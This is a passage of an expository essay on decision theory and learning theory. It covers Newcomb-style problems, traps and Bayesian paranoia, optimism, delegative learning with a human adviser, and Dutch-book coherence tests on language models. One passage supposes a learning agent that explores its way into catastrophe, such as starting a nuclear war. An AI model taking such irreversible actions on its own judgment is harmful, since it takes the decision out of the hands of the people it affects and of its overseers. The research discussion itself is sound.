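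The agent picks the policy whose largest expected loss is smallest, and branches that disappear add no loss. Let losing $100 count as a loss of 1, gaining $10,000 as 0 and breaking even as about 0.99. If the agent pays and nature predicts this correctly, the expected loss is 0.5. If nature instead predicts a refusal, the heads branch disappears and the tails branch contributes about 0.495. The largest expected loss is therefore 0.5 for paying and 0.99 for refusing, so the agent pays. It can test the hypothesis by paying and checking whether it gains about $4,950 a round.

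The method fails on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing the million. If he predicts that the agent would take both, the second box is empty. The agent then never gets a chance to contradict the prediction, so the method never rules it out. The agent learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy, so a policy of taking both seems no worse than leaving the $1,000.

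A little noise makes the belief learnable, because the situation it concerns then sometimes occurs. If the predictor mistakenly fills the box 1% of the time, an agent that leaves the $1,000 whenever the box is full contradicts the bad prediction on those occasions. After 500 rounds, that branch has only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its weight left.

### The last encounter and the slow predictor

In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Demski agreed with Kosoy that a theory of choice shouldn't be separate from a theory of learning, but he objected to treating every problem as a repeated one.

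Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box today costs the agent $1,000 and brings it $1 million next time. If the next encounter is so far off that the agent values a dollar then at less than a tenth of a cent today, it will take both boxes. Kosoy saw nothing wrong with this, because such an agent prefers a small gain now. Demski agreed for the case where the predictor begins with a fixed guess. But if the predictor has studied the agent's program before the first round, an agent that takes one box does better even in that round, so impatience doesn't justify taking both.

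The last encounter raises a similar difficulty. An agent with no later rounds to protect has no reason to leave the $1,000, and a predictor can foresee this and leave the box empty. If both know which round is the last, the agent's choice in the second-to-last round can't affect the last one, so it takes both boxes there too, and so on for many earlier rounds. Kosoy replied that the agents worth studying start out ignorant and need a long future in which to learn. An agent must also find out that a predictor gets the first round right. If it learns this by meeting many predictors, it will again learn that taking one box brings the money.

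Demski also asked about a predictor that thinks much more slowly than the agent. Kosoy said that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can understand it completely and will take one box to train it, but if it ignores those choices, the agent will take both boxes. Kosoy doubted that a weak predictor makes a fair test in general, and joked about a one-line program that always defects, with a code comment claiming it does so only because it knows you will defect.

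Demski suggests instead that the agent could practise in thought. In his essay "Do Sufficiently Advanced Agents Use Logic?", the agent need not have met the predictor before, because it can learn by reasoning about similar but smaller cases. It could spend the first part of its thinking time on randomly chosen practice problems, treating each as a one-off. It might then notice that deciding early gives better results when a slow predictor is trying to follow its thoughts. Logical inductors already learn similarly, from patterns among sentences rather than from events.

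Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and sketched a repeated version. The predictor simulates the agent and succeeds only if the agent runs no program that is too computationally demanding for the predictor. The agent can learn the incomplete hypothesis that the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates and runs no such program. Learning this guarantees the agent the payoff from mutual cooperation.

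By this stage, they disagreed mainly about which experiences count. If thought experiments count, an agent can learn how to act in a situation it will face only once. But the agent can't learn by reasoning about small cases that the stranger in front of it is a predictor, so it still needs ordinary evidence for that.

### Meaning, usefulness and fair tests

Kosoy's claim sounds like verificationism, the view that a statement has meaning only if some experience could count for or against it. *This Territory Does Not Exist*, a forum essay, defends a version in which claims about what "really exists" beyond our predictions are incoherent. It exempts mathematical and logical beliefs, which critics have long used against verificationism. The essay opposes rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the world contains much that we don't sense directly, such as atoms.

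Kosoy's claim is about forms of belief, though, not individual beliefs. A logical inductor assigns prices to sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute, and it still comes with an algorithm for learning prices in general. So a form of belief can pass Kosoy's test even if many beliefs of that form can never be checked.

Taken literally, the claim is still mistaken in a similar way. In 2019 Kosoy knew of no hypothesis that could both express the mugger's behaviour and be learned without commitments. Yet everyone in the discussion understood what the mugger does, and anyone could calculate that paying is worth $4,950 a round. With the later, richer hypotheses, agents could use a belief that already made sense. A form of belief can also get its meaning from its role in choice. For Savage, a credence of 0.6 in rain summarizes which bets the forecaster prefers, and she can have those preferences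 on her first morning, however she came by them.

The claim is more convincing if it is about usefulness. Two causal graphs could describe the daily Newcomb game. One has an arrow from the forecaster's choice to the money. In the other, her character causes both her choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines the money. If the predictor is never wrong, both graphs fit every round she plays. But under causal decision theory, she should take one box if the first graph is right and both if the second is, so the theory's recommendation depends on a difference she can't detect from her winnings.

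A causal decision theorist can reply that she has other evidence. She might watch the predictor seal the box an hour before she chooses, and she knows from wide experience that later events don't change earlier ones. This is a good reply, but wide experience doesn't always correct causal beliefs. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models agents who act on their causal beliefs and revise them in light of the results. An agent can reach a steady state in which she chooses the best action according to a mistaken model, and the model explains all the results. Her method for revising causal graphs isn't guaranteed to lead her to the right one.

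The form of belief that learning produces can also affect the choice of decision theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) bases its agents on evidential decision theory, partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions, and partly because it gives the agents new ways to cooperate. The first reason is close to what Kosoy recommends, but it doesn't make evidential decision theory correct, since conditional probabilities lead the owner to pay in XOR blackmail.

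Chris Leong, another commenter, objected that a model that separates learning from choice can be useful even if real agents can't separate them. Calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, but we can use it to find the volume of a ball without believing that space is. This is a fair defence of decision theory as an approximation. In repeated Newcomb problems, however, the learning process affects which arrows the agent's model contains, and so which act the theory recommends.

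Kosoy also uses learnability to decide which problems are "fair", meaning that a rational agent should be able to solve them. Kosoy was not convinced that counterfactual mugging is fair. It does seem unreasonable to blame an agent for losing money under a rule it had no way to discover. But this standard could let a theorist call a problem unfair simply because a favoured method fails on it. Counterfactual mugging looked unfair in 2019 and solvable a few years later, although the problem hadn't changed. A sounder test would be whether any agent could discover the rule, not whether the hypotheses now in use can express it.

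### Decisions that come only once

Suppose the forecaster will play Newcomb's game once in her life, and trustworthy people have told her the rules. A defender of Savage or Jeffrey would say that her preferences and credences are all she needs, and that they should be consistent. She can't wait for a long-run average, and a guarantee about thousands of rounds is compatible with either choice in a single round.

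Kosoy would ask how the agent came to believe the rules. Perhaps she trusts her informants because they have been right before, or has seen the predictor succeed with other people. Either way, her credences depend on earlier learning. The defender can accept this and still deny that learning determines the form of her credences. People have to decide about marriages and wars without a series of similar cases to learn from, but they can at least check whether their beliefs are consistent.

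But consistency doesn't determine how many boxes she should take. Savage's theory needs states that don't depend on her choice. If she counts "full" and "empty" as such states, it recommends taking both boxes. Jeffrey's theory needs her credence that the box is full given each choice, and if she trusts the predictor, it recommends taking one. Both theories rely on a judgement about how her choice is connected to the money, but neither explains how she should reach it. That makes them incomplete, which is a weaker charge than that their models have no meaning. A learning algorithm could supply the judgement if she had enough relevant experience, or enough practice in thought. Otherwise, she has to choose using whatever judgement she already has.

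## Irreversible choices, where learning guarantees run out

Most learning guarantees tolerate early mistakes, because a long enough future makes up for them. This fails when one wrong act causes a loss that later learning cannot repair. Learning theorists call such a situation a trap.

Kosoy gave an example in a 2018 online discussion of a research agenda on the theory of intelligent agents. A panel has two buttons, A and B. One leads to Heaven and the other to Hell, and pressing one is the only way to find out which. An agent that presses neither within a minute goes to Hell anyway.

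### Two buttons

Let Heaven give a reward of 1 a day forever and Hell give 0. Button A leads to Heaven in world X, and button B does in world Y. An agent that knew which world it was in would receive 1 a day. Suppose a policy presses A with probability p and B otherwise.

1. In world X it earns p a day on average, so its average regret is 1 − p.
2. In world Y it earns 1 − p a day on average, so its average regret is p.
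3. The two regrets sum to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of days, so a longer horizon doesn't help. No policy's average regret tends to zero in both X and Y, so no class that contains both worlds is learnable, including the class of all computable environments.

A coherent agent has no such difficulty. If its credence in X is 0.7, it presses A and expects 0.7 a day. Another agent with a credence of 0.3 presses B and expects the same. Both satisfy Savage's axioms, but one will spend eternity in Hell, and consistency gives no reason to prefer either prior.

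Whether the panel contains a trap also depends on which uncertainty we treat as the agent's ignorance and which as chance in the world. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to Heaven. The agent then has only one hypothesis, under which every policy that presses a button earns 0.5 a day on average, so the regret is zero. Kosoy acknowledged that the notion of a trap depends on this distinction. The distinction does not affect which button an agent that maximizes expected utility should press.

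### Guarantees or a good prior

Jessica Taylor, Kosoy's main critic in the discussion, didn't think a theory should rule out either X or Y. She proposed giving up guarantees over broad classes of environments and relying on an AIXI-like agent with a fixed, well-chosen prior. She argued that people avoid some disasters by thinking rather than by trial and error. Her examples were nuclear war, where nobody could test theories of deterrence by starting wars, and CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer.

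She thought that algorithms with broad guarantees would be dangerous in a world like ours. One such algorithm, posterior sampling, draws a hypothesis at random according to its current credences, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. It does well in environments without traps. But if it gives 5% credence to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be good, perhaps because war would destroy other dangerous technology, it has a 5% chance of starting one in each learning period.

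Kosoy answered that a learning algorithm needn't try everything, and aimed to describe environments in which an agent can learn enough about a trap before reaching it. In Taylor's example, Kosoy expected a suitable algorithm to reject the pro-war hypothesis before acting on it, but had no formal account of how.

Kosoy also objected to relying on a prior. If an agent with a certain prior does well in our world, the theory should explain why, since otherwise its success is a coincidence. Human intelligence evolved in a fairly narrow environment, yet it later enabled people to reach the moon. That is easier to understand if intelligence works in most environments than if it is only good on average over some vast collection of them.

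Taylor replied that evolution selects the priors that work from among many, so the success of any particular animal isn't a coincidence. But she conceded that we need to explain why there is a simple prior that works well in our universe, and that Bayesian theory doesn't explain this for agents with limited computing power.

Kosoy has since raised a practical objection as well. When traps are possible, finding the policy with the highest expected utility can be intractable, even with a few hypotheses that each describe a small, deterministic environment. The policy a coherent agent would choose always exists, but an agent may be unable to work it out in time.

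Taylor has the stronger argument about what to do at the panel, since the agent must press a button and no learning guarantee determines which one. But her proposal doesn't explain how to recognize a good prior, and some priors that look harmless are very bad.

### Bayesian paranoia

Kosoy's example is an agent that suspects that lifting its left arm will send it to Hell. Suppose its life is worth 0.90 if it never lifts the arm, 0.95 if it lifts the arm harmlessly, and 0 if it goes to Hell. With a 6% credence in Hell, lifting the arm has an expected value of only 0.94 × 0.95, or about 0.89, so the agent never lifts it. Everything it then observes is equally likely whether or not its fear is justified, so conditionalization leaves its credence at 6%. The agent is coherent, but if its fear is unfounded, it will never find out. Kosoy calls this Bayesian paranoia.

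Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such fears can support almost any behaviour. They studied AIXI, whose prior is universal, meaning that it gives positive weight to every environment in a class that includes all the computable ones. Rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1 and Hell is worth 0. Pick any computable policy, however silly, and a small number ε, and build a new prior from two parts:

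- a weight of 1/2 on an environment that behaves just like an ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, and sends it to Hell forever if it ever departs from it;
- a weight of ε/2 on the ordinary mixture itself.

The new prior is still universal, because the second part includes every environment. While the agent follows the policy, both parts make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay fixed, at 100 to 1 in favour of the environment with Hell when ε = 0.01. Departing from the policy can be worth at most 1/101, or just under 0.01. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as the policy's value under the ordinary mixture exceeds 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because the fear of Hell can keep an agent loyal to any ideology.

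Leike and Hutter's second construction makes every policy optimal. For an agent that cares only about its first m steps, they define a universal computer on which each program begins with m random digits that scramble the agent's first m acts. If there are two possible acts, each digit determines whether to swap them. The environment receives a random series of acts whatever the agent chooses, so the agent's rewards don't depend on its choices. Leike and Hutter admit that this computer is unnatural, since it has no program of m digits or fewer, and that the result fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the computer stays the same.

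They also prove that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Pareto optimality therefore can't be used to distinguish a sensible agent from one that does nothing.

Solomonoff's predictor is less sensitive than AIXI to the choice of universal Turing machine, because it observes the next outcome whatever it forecasts, while an agent observes only the results of its own actions. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but generally not the value of actions it avoids.

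The dogmatic prior is coherent and rules nothing out. A Bayesian can fairly say that nobody would choose it, but must justify that objection on other grounds. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is relative to the choice of universal computer.

### Adding optimism

Leike and Hutter mention two remedies, extra exploration and optimism. Both would get the paranoid agent to lift its arm. Sunehag and Hutter had already tried to connect optimism with the consistency tradition.

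*Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) considers an agent that accepts or rejects contracts, each of which specifies a gain or loss for every possible outcome. The axioms require the agent to have an opinion on every contract and to find a contract acceptable exactly when it finds the reverse contract rejectable. Sums and positive multiples of acceptable contracts must also be acceptable. The agent must accept any contract that cannot lose and never accept one that loses in every case. With finitely many outcomes, these axioms imply a unique set of probabilities such that the agent accepts contracts with a positive expected value and rejects those with a negative one. The proof uses a separating hyperplane, as de Finetti's theorem does.

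Sunehag and Hutter then add a learning guarantee. Suppose the agent gives positive weight to every environment on a countable list, and there are policies that would eventually succeed in whichever one is true. Then the ratio of the agent's future reward to the best reward still available approaches one.

The words "still available" make this guarantee much weaker than it looks. Suppose Hell pays a tiny positive reward instead of nothing. After pressing the wrong button, the agent can get only that reward, but it gets all of it, so its proportion is 1 and it counts as asymptotically optimal in Hell. Kosoy therefore measures success from the first day and lets the agent's concern for the distant future grow without limit, so that an early mistake always counts, and no policy succeeds at the panel by that standard.

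*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), the sequel to the 2011 paper, adds optimism. An optimistic agent acts as if the best environment that still fits its experience were the true one. If the agent with the left arm is optimistic, it assumes that lifting the arm is worth 0.95, lifts it and learns the truth. The paper proves that optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal for finite and compact classes of environments. For deterministic environments, it also proves a bound on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is worth much less than the best one.

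At the panel, an optimistic agent may press any button, since each leads to Heaven in some world. In one of the two worlds, a single mistake sends it to Hell, and a limit on the number of mistakes doesn't prevent that.

Optimism also conflicts with the axioms. Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance of rain is between 0.5 and 0.8 and values every bet at its best case. She will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and up to 50 cents for one that returns $1 if it stays dry. If she judges the bets separately, she will pay up to $1.30 for a guaranteed dollar. Each contract is acceptable to her but their sum isn't, which violates the axiom about sums. Combining optimism with rationality axioms therefore requires weakening the axioms, and a prior is then no longer enough to determine what the agent does.

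Kosoy suspects that some optimism is part of rationality anyway, and thinks optimism has a good record. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because if one of those experiments had destroyed the world, nobody would have survived to observe the failure.

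### What the repairs assume

One way to recover a guarantee is to assume that there are no traps. Many theorems assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, or that the environment regularly resets. An agent that uses posterior sampling or optimism then loses only time. Kosoy speculated that humanity has been in roughly this position, because it is hard for one person or a small group to ruin everyone. Each human life would then be like one round of a repeated game, in which later players use what earlier ones learned. Taylor thought foreseeable technology made this false of our world. The agent also can't have learned that there are no traps. Experience can show that the acts it has tried were reversible, but the agent hasn't tried the panel's buttons.

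A weaker assumption is that traps come with warning signs. Small-scale experiments can reveal the risk of a large-scale disaster, and a theory that predicts a trap may also predict something harmless that people can check first. Reasoning can therefore protect people from dangers they have never met, but only if the same laws govern the harmless cases and the fatal one. A world could follow the known laws in every experiment so far and break them when someone presses the next button, much as grue emeralds change colour on a certain date. To exclude such worlds, or give them little weight, an agent needs a prior belief that no safe experiment can confirm.

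Another repair is to start from a policy that rarely enters traps and limit how far the agent may depart from it. In the simplest version, the agent never makes any act more than k times as likely as the starting policy would. Its chance of entering a trap at any step is then at most k times the starting policy's. If the starting policy's risk is one in a million and k is 100, the agent's risk is at most one in 10,000. The agent has to take the one-in-a-million figure on trust, because an agent that had merely been lucky would also remember a long run without disaster.

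Kosoy points out that the existence of a safe policy is by itself a nearly empty assumption, because for any learnable class, the learning algorithm can serve as the safe policy. The assumption becomes informative only with a further restriction, such as a limit on the starting policy's computing power.

The third repair is to give the agent an adviser. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent sometimes hands control to a person and learns from their choices which acts are safe. The guarantee holds if the adviser avoids traps and takes the best act with at least some minimum probability. At the panel, the agent would let the adviser press the button. The hypothesis class can then include both X and Y, but it must exclude worlds in which the adviser presses the wrong button. If the adviser might be wrong in either world, the agent can't tell whether to follow the advice or do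 the opposite, and the two-button proof applies again.

Taylor doubted that a suitable adviser would exist, because someone who doesn't understand nuclear reactors can't judge which steps are safe once an AI has begun to build one. Kosoy suggested that the adviser keep a diary of reasons and that the AI keep one in the same style, so that the AI would avoid plans it hadn't explained. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out that one of Kosoy's schemes still depends on people behaving well, for instance by giving well-calibrated probabilities of success.

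The adviser's knowledge must also have come from somewhere. Children explore freely because their parents keep them out of danger, and parents learned about many dangers from earlier generations. Some caution, such as the fear of heights, is probably inherited. Kosoy grants that this chain has to end somewhere. A species could evolve a fear of cliffs because some of its members fell off them and others survived to have offspring, but it can't evolve to avoid a trap that kills every member at once.

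## What each account lets an observer infer about an agent's beliefs

When an agent may have to make an irreversible choice, other people have good reason to find out beforehand what it believes. Often they can observe only its behaviour. How much they can infer from that behaviour depends on whether they treat the agent as a consistent chooser or a successful learner.

### Choices as a measuring instrument

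If the forecaster's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, an observer can measure her credence in rain by finding which sets of coin sequences she would rather bet on than on rain. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that chooses between two treatments. An agent that chooses optimally switches from one treatment to the other where the two have equal expected utility. An observer who knows the agent's utilities can solve that equation for its estimates of the treatments' effects.

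The observer needs to know the utilities because the same choices can fit different pairs of credences and utilities, as the taxi fare example showed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tries to separate credences from utilities in a language model that moves around a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. It estimates the model's beliefs from activity inside the network and uses the model's moves only to estimate its values. Any expected loss then divides into a part from acting against its own beliefs and a part from not knowing the true state. This division is only as reliable as the method for reading beliefs from the network, which needs its own justification.

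### How many choices an observer needs

Savage's theorem uses preferences between all possible acts, but a real observer sees only finitely many choices. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, ask when these are enough. Their observer sees a subject choose between pairs of bets, assumes that the subject follows a certain theory of choice, and tries to predict her choices between new pairs. Only the observer learns in this setup, as the subject's beliefs stay fixed.

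A theory of choice is learnable if, after enough questions, an observer will probably predict nearly all of the subject's new choices correctly. The same number of questions must be enough whatever the subject's preferences within the theory, and whatever distribution the questions come from. A theory is learnable exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. This dimension is the size of the largest set of questions for which the theory can fit every possible pattern of answers.

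Suppose the observer offers two bets, one at a time. The first wins $2 if it rains and loses $1 if it stays dry, and the second does the reverse. If the subject maximizes expected winnings with a single credence in rain, she takes the first bet when that credence is at least 1/3 and the second when it is at most 2/3. She must therefore take at least one, so the observer can reject expected utility if she refuses both. A subject who uses the worst-case rule with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 values each bet at −10 cents and refuses both. With other ranges, she would take both bets or just one, so no combination of choices on these two bets could refute the worst-case theory.

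| Theory | VC dimension | Learnable by the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Grows in proportion to the number of states | Yes |
| Choquet expected utility | Grows exponentially with the number of states | Yes, but from very many choices |
| Worst case over a credal set, two states | 2 | Yes |
| Worst case over a credal set, three or more states | Infinite | No |

With ten states, 11 questions are enough to ensure that expected utility rules out some pattern of answers. Choquet expected utility gives each event its own weight, and the weights needn't add up as probabilities do. Under this theory, the same guarantee requires more than 250 questions for ten states and more than 180,000 for twenty. Ten states form 252 events of five states each. If the observer offers a ticket on each of these events for half its prize, a Choquet agent could buy any selection of the tickets and refuse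 the rest.

The worst-case result has a geometric explanation. With three states, a bet is a point in three-dimensional space, and Basu and Echenique consider the bets on one plane. On that plane, a subject with a single distribution accepts the bets on one side of a straight line, while a worst-case subject accepts those inside a convex region, which can have any number of corners. If the observer places a thousand bets along a curve that bends outward, then for any selection of them, some convex region includes those and excludes the rest. With two states, the plane becomes a line and the region has only two ends, so it can no longer separate every selection of bets from the rest.

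These results assume that the subject values every dollar equally. If the observer had to learn her utilities too, every theory would be harder to learn. But the worst-case theory becomes learnable if the observer can put an upper limit on the number of corners of the subject's credal set. It also helps if the observer can choose the questions. Asking the subject for the highest price at which she would buy a rain ticket and the lowest at which she would sell one gives the observer her whole range of probabilities for rain in two answers.

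An agent with a credal set may still learn a great deal about its environment, as the robust-bandit results show. But because its hypotheses can leave part of the world undescribed, its beliefs are hard for an observer to discover.

### What good performance reveals

The forecaster who remembers only her average winnings buys a rain ticket every day because doing so has made her money. An observer who assumed Savage's axioms would infer that her credence in rain is higher than the ticket's price, but she has no credence in rain. An observer using the learning account would infer from her success only that her choices track whatever her winnings depend on.

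Success at many different tasks reveals more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. They assume that an agent achieves each such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy would. They don't assume Savage's axioms or any other principle of rationality. They prove that an observer can then work out from the agent's policy alone an estimate of the probability P that an act leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

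√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In this method, an observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and notes which it pursues. For example, a robot could aim for a door to open on at most 30 of its next 50 attempts, or on more than 30. By varying that threshold and seeing where the robot switches goals, the observer can estimate how often the door opens.

For an optimal agent with n = 51 and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best policy, the bound rises to about 0.14. For a rare event with a true probability of 0.001, an optimal agent's error can be about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events.

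The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover environments with traps. It fails for agents that are competent only at goals they can reach in a single step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals puts no useful limit on the probabilities.

The observer recovers an approximate model of the environment. An agent that uses a narrow range of probabilities might perform just as well, and the method would return a single estimate for that agent too. So good performance doesn't show that an agent holds one probability distribution.

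An observer who has watched an agent in only one environment may be unable to predict it in another, even if it performs perfectly and has a single model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments affect patients' health and blood pressure. The first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, so the AI prescribes the second. Now suppose its patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the AI has observed, but they disagree about these patients:

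| | First treatment works | Second treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| One causal model | 20% | 80% |
| The other causal model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will prescribe the second treatment if it has learned one model and the first if it has learned the other, and no one can tell from its record which it has learned. Savage's observer would ask it to choose between bets on the new patients. Its choices would show which model it has learned, provided that its bets and prescriptions come from the same model.

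### Testing language models for coherence

Researchers can ask a language model far more questions than they can ask a person, so they can test its coherence thoroughly. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that whether a model ought to be coherent depends on its training. On their view, coherence norms apply only to states that are defective when false, such as beliefs, and not to imagination. Training on text alone doesn't give a model such states, because it rewards the model for predicting what people write, including their contradictions. Further training that rewards true answers can turn the model's internal states into beliefs, and Joyce's accuracy argument for coherent credences then applies to the model too.

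Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim by how it answers when asked whether the claim is true. The credence is the probability of a yes divided by the probability of either a yes or a no, counting equivalent phrases. If the model answers yes with probability 0.6, no with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.75. The definition doesn't work for a model that lies. It is also unclear what an incoherent result means, since Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness is subject to two conflicting standards. They also doubt that conditionalization applies to current models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model.

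Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty in training. For a list of stated probabilities p,

L(p) = the largest profit that a bookie can guarantee per dollar of total stakes

L(p) is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, and a computer can calculate it by linear programming without using the outcomes. The forecaster who gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.05, since a bookie who stakes 50 cents on each ticket makes a sure 5 cents. The penalty is also her distance from the nearest coherent credences, 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 from hers. Andrews suggests similar penalties for inconsistent purchases and investments, using theorems that, unlike Savage's, apply to a finite list of choices.

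The penalty assumes that a rational agent has a single probability for every event. A logical inductor that prices a sentence at 90 cents and its negation at 5 cents would get a penalty of 0.025, despite its learning guarantee. Andrews acknowledges that the choice of axioms matters and that weaker ones allow credal sets.

Andrews reports no experiments in that paper, but Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the same quantity in 15 models. They gave each model 60 days of returns for a stock and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the models estimated the probability of each event in a separate session. The main test covered 100 combinations of stock and date. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave two neighbouring ranges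 probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave their union 0.8167. A bookie betting against these answers could make a sure profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

The average guaranteed profit was 0.2 cents per dollar against the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared error ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

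In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence depended heavily on how it was questioned. Irrelevant remarks could increase the incoherence about tenfold, and a user's comment that their gut feeling was 70% was among those that increased it most. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were the same all five times. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities at once, the incoherence almost vanished. Whether the model counts as coherent therefore depends partly on whether answers from separate sessions express the beliefs of one agent at one time.

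Passing the test would show only that some probability distribution fits the answers. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No bookie can exploit this forecaster, who gives probability 1 to each event that includes such a rise and 0 to the rest. But whenever the return falls outside the top range, 8 of the 14 answers are completely wrong, and the average squared error is 0.57. The test also doesn't show whether a system would correct such an error, since coherent credences may never respond to experience.

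Training a model to avoid Dutch books can produce similar failures. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a small language model on factual questions while penalizing it for inconsistency between claims and their negations, and between two ways of asking the same question. Inconsistency over negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs the model's credences stopped tracking the truth. In these kinds of failure, the model either gave every claim a credence of 0.5 or gave extreme credences that were consistent with one another but not with the facts.

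Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate credences in claims known to be true or false. Eight of ten runs now met the standard for stability, and average accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for models trained without either penalty. In a larger model the two penalties together were less reliable, and one of four runs ended with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing.
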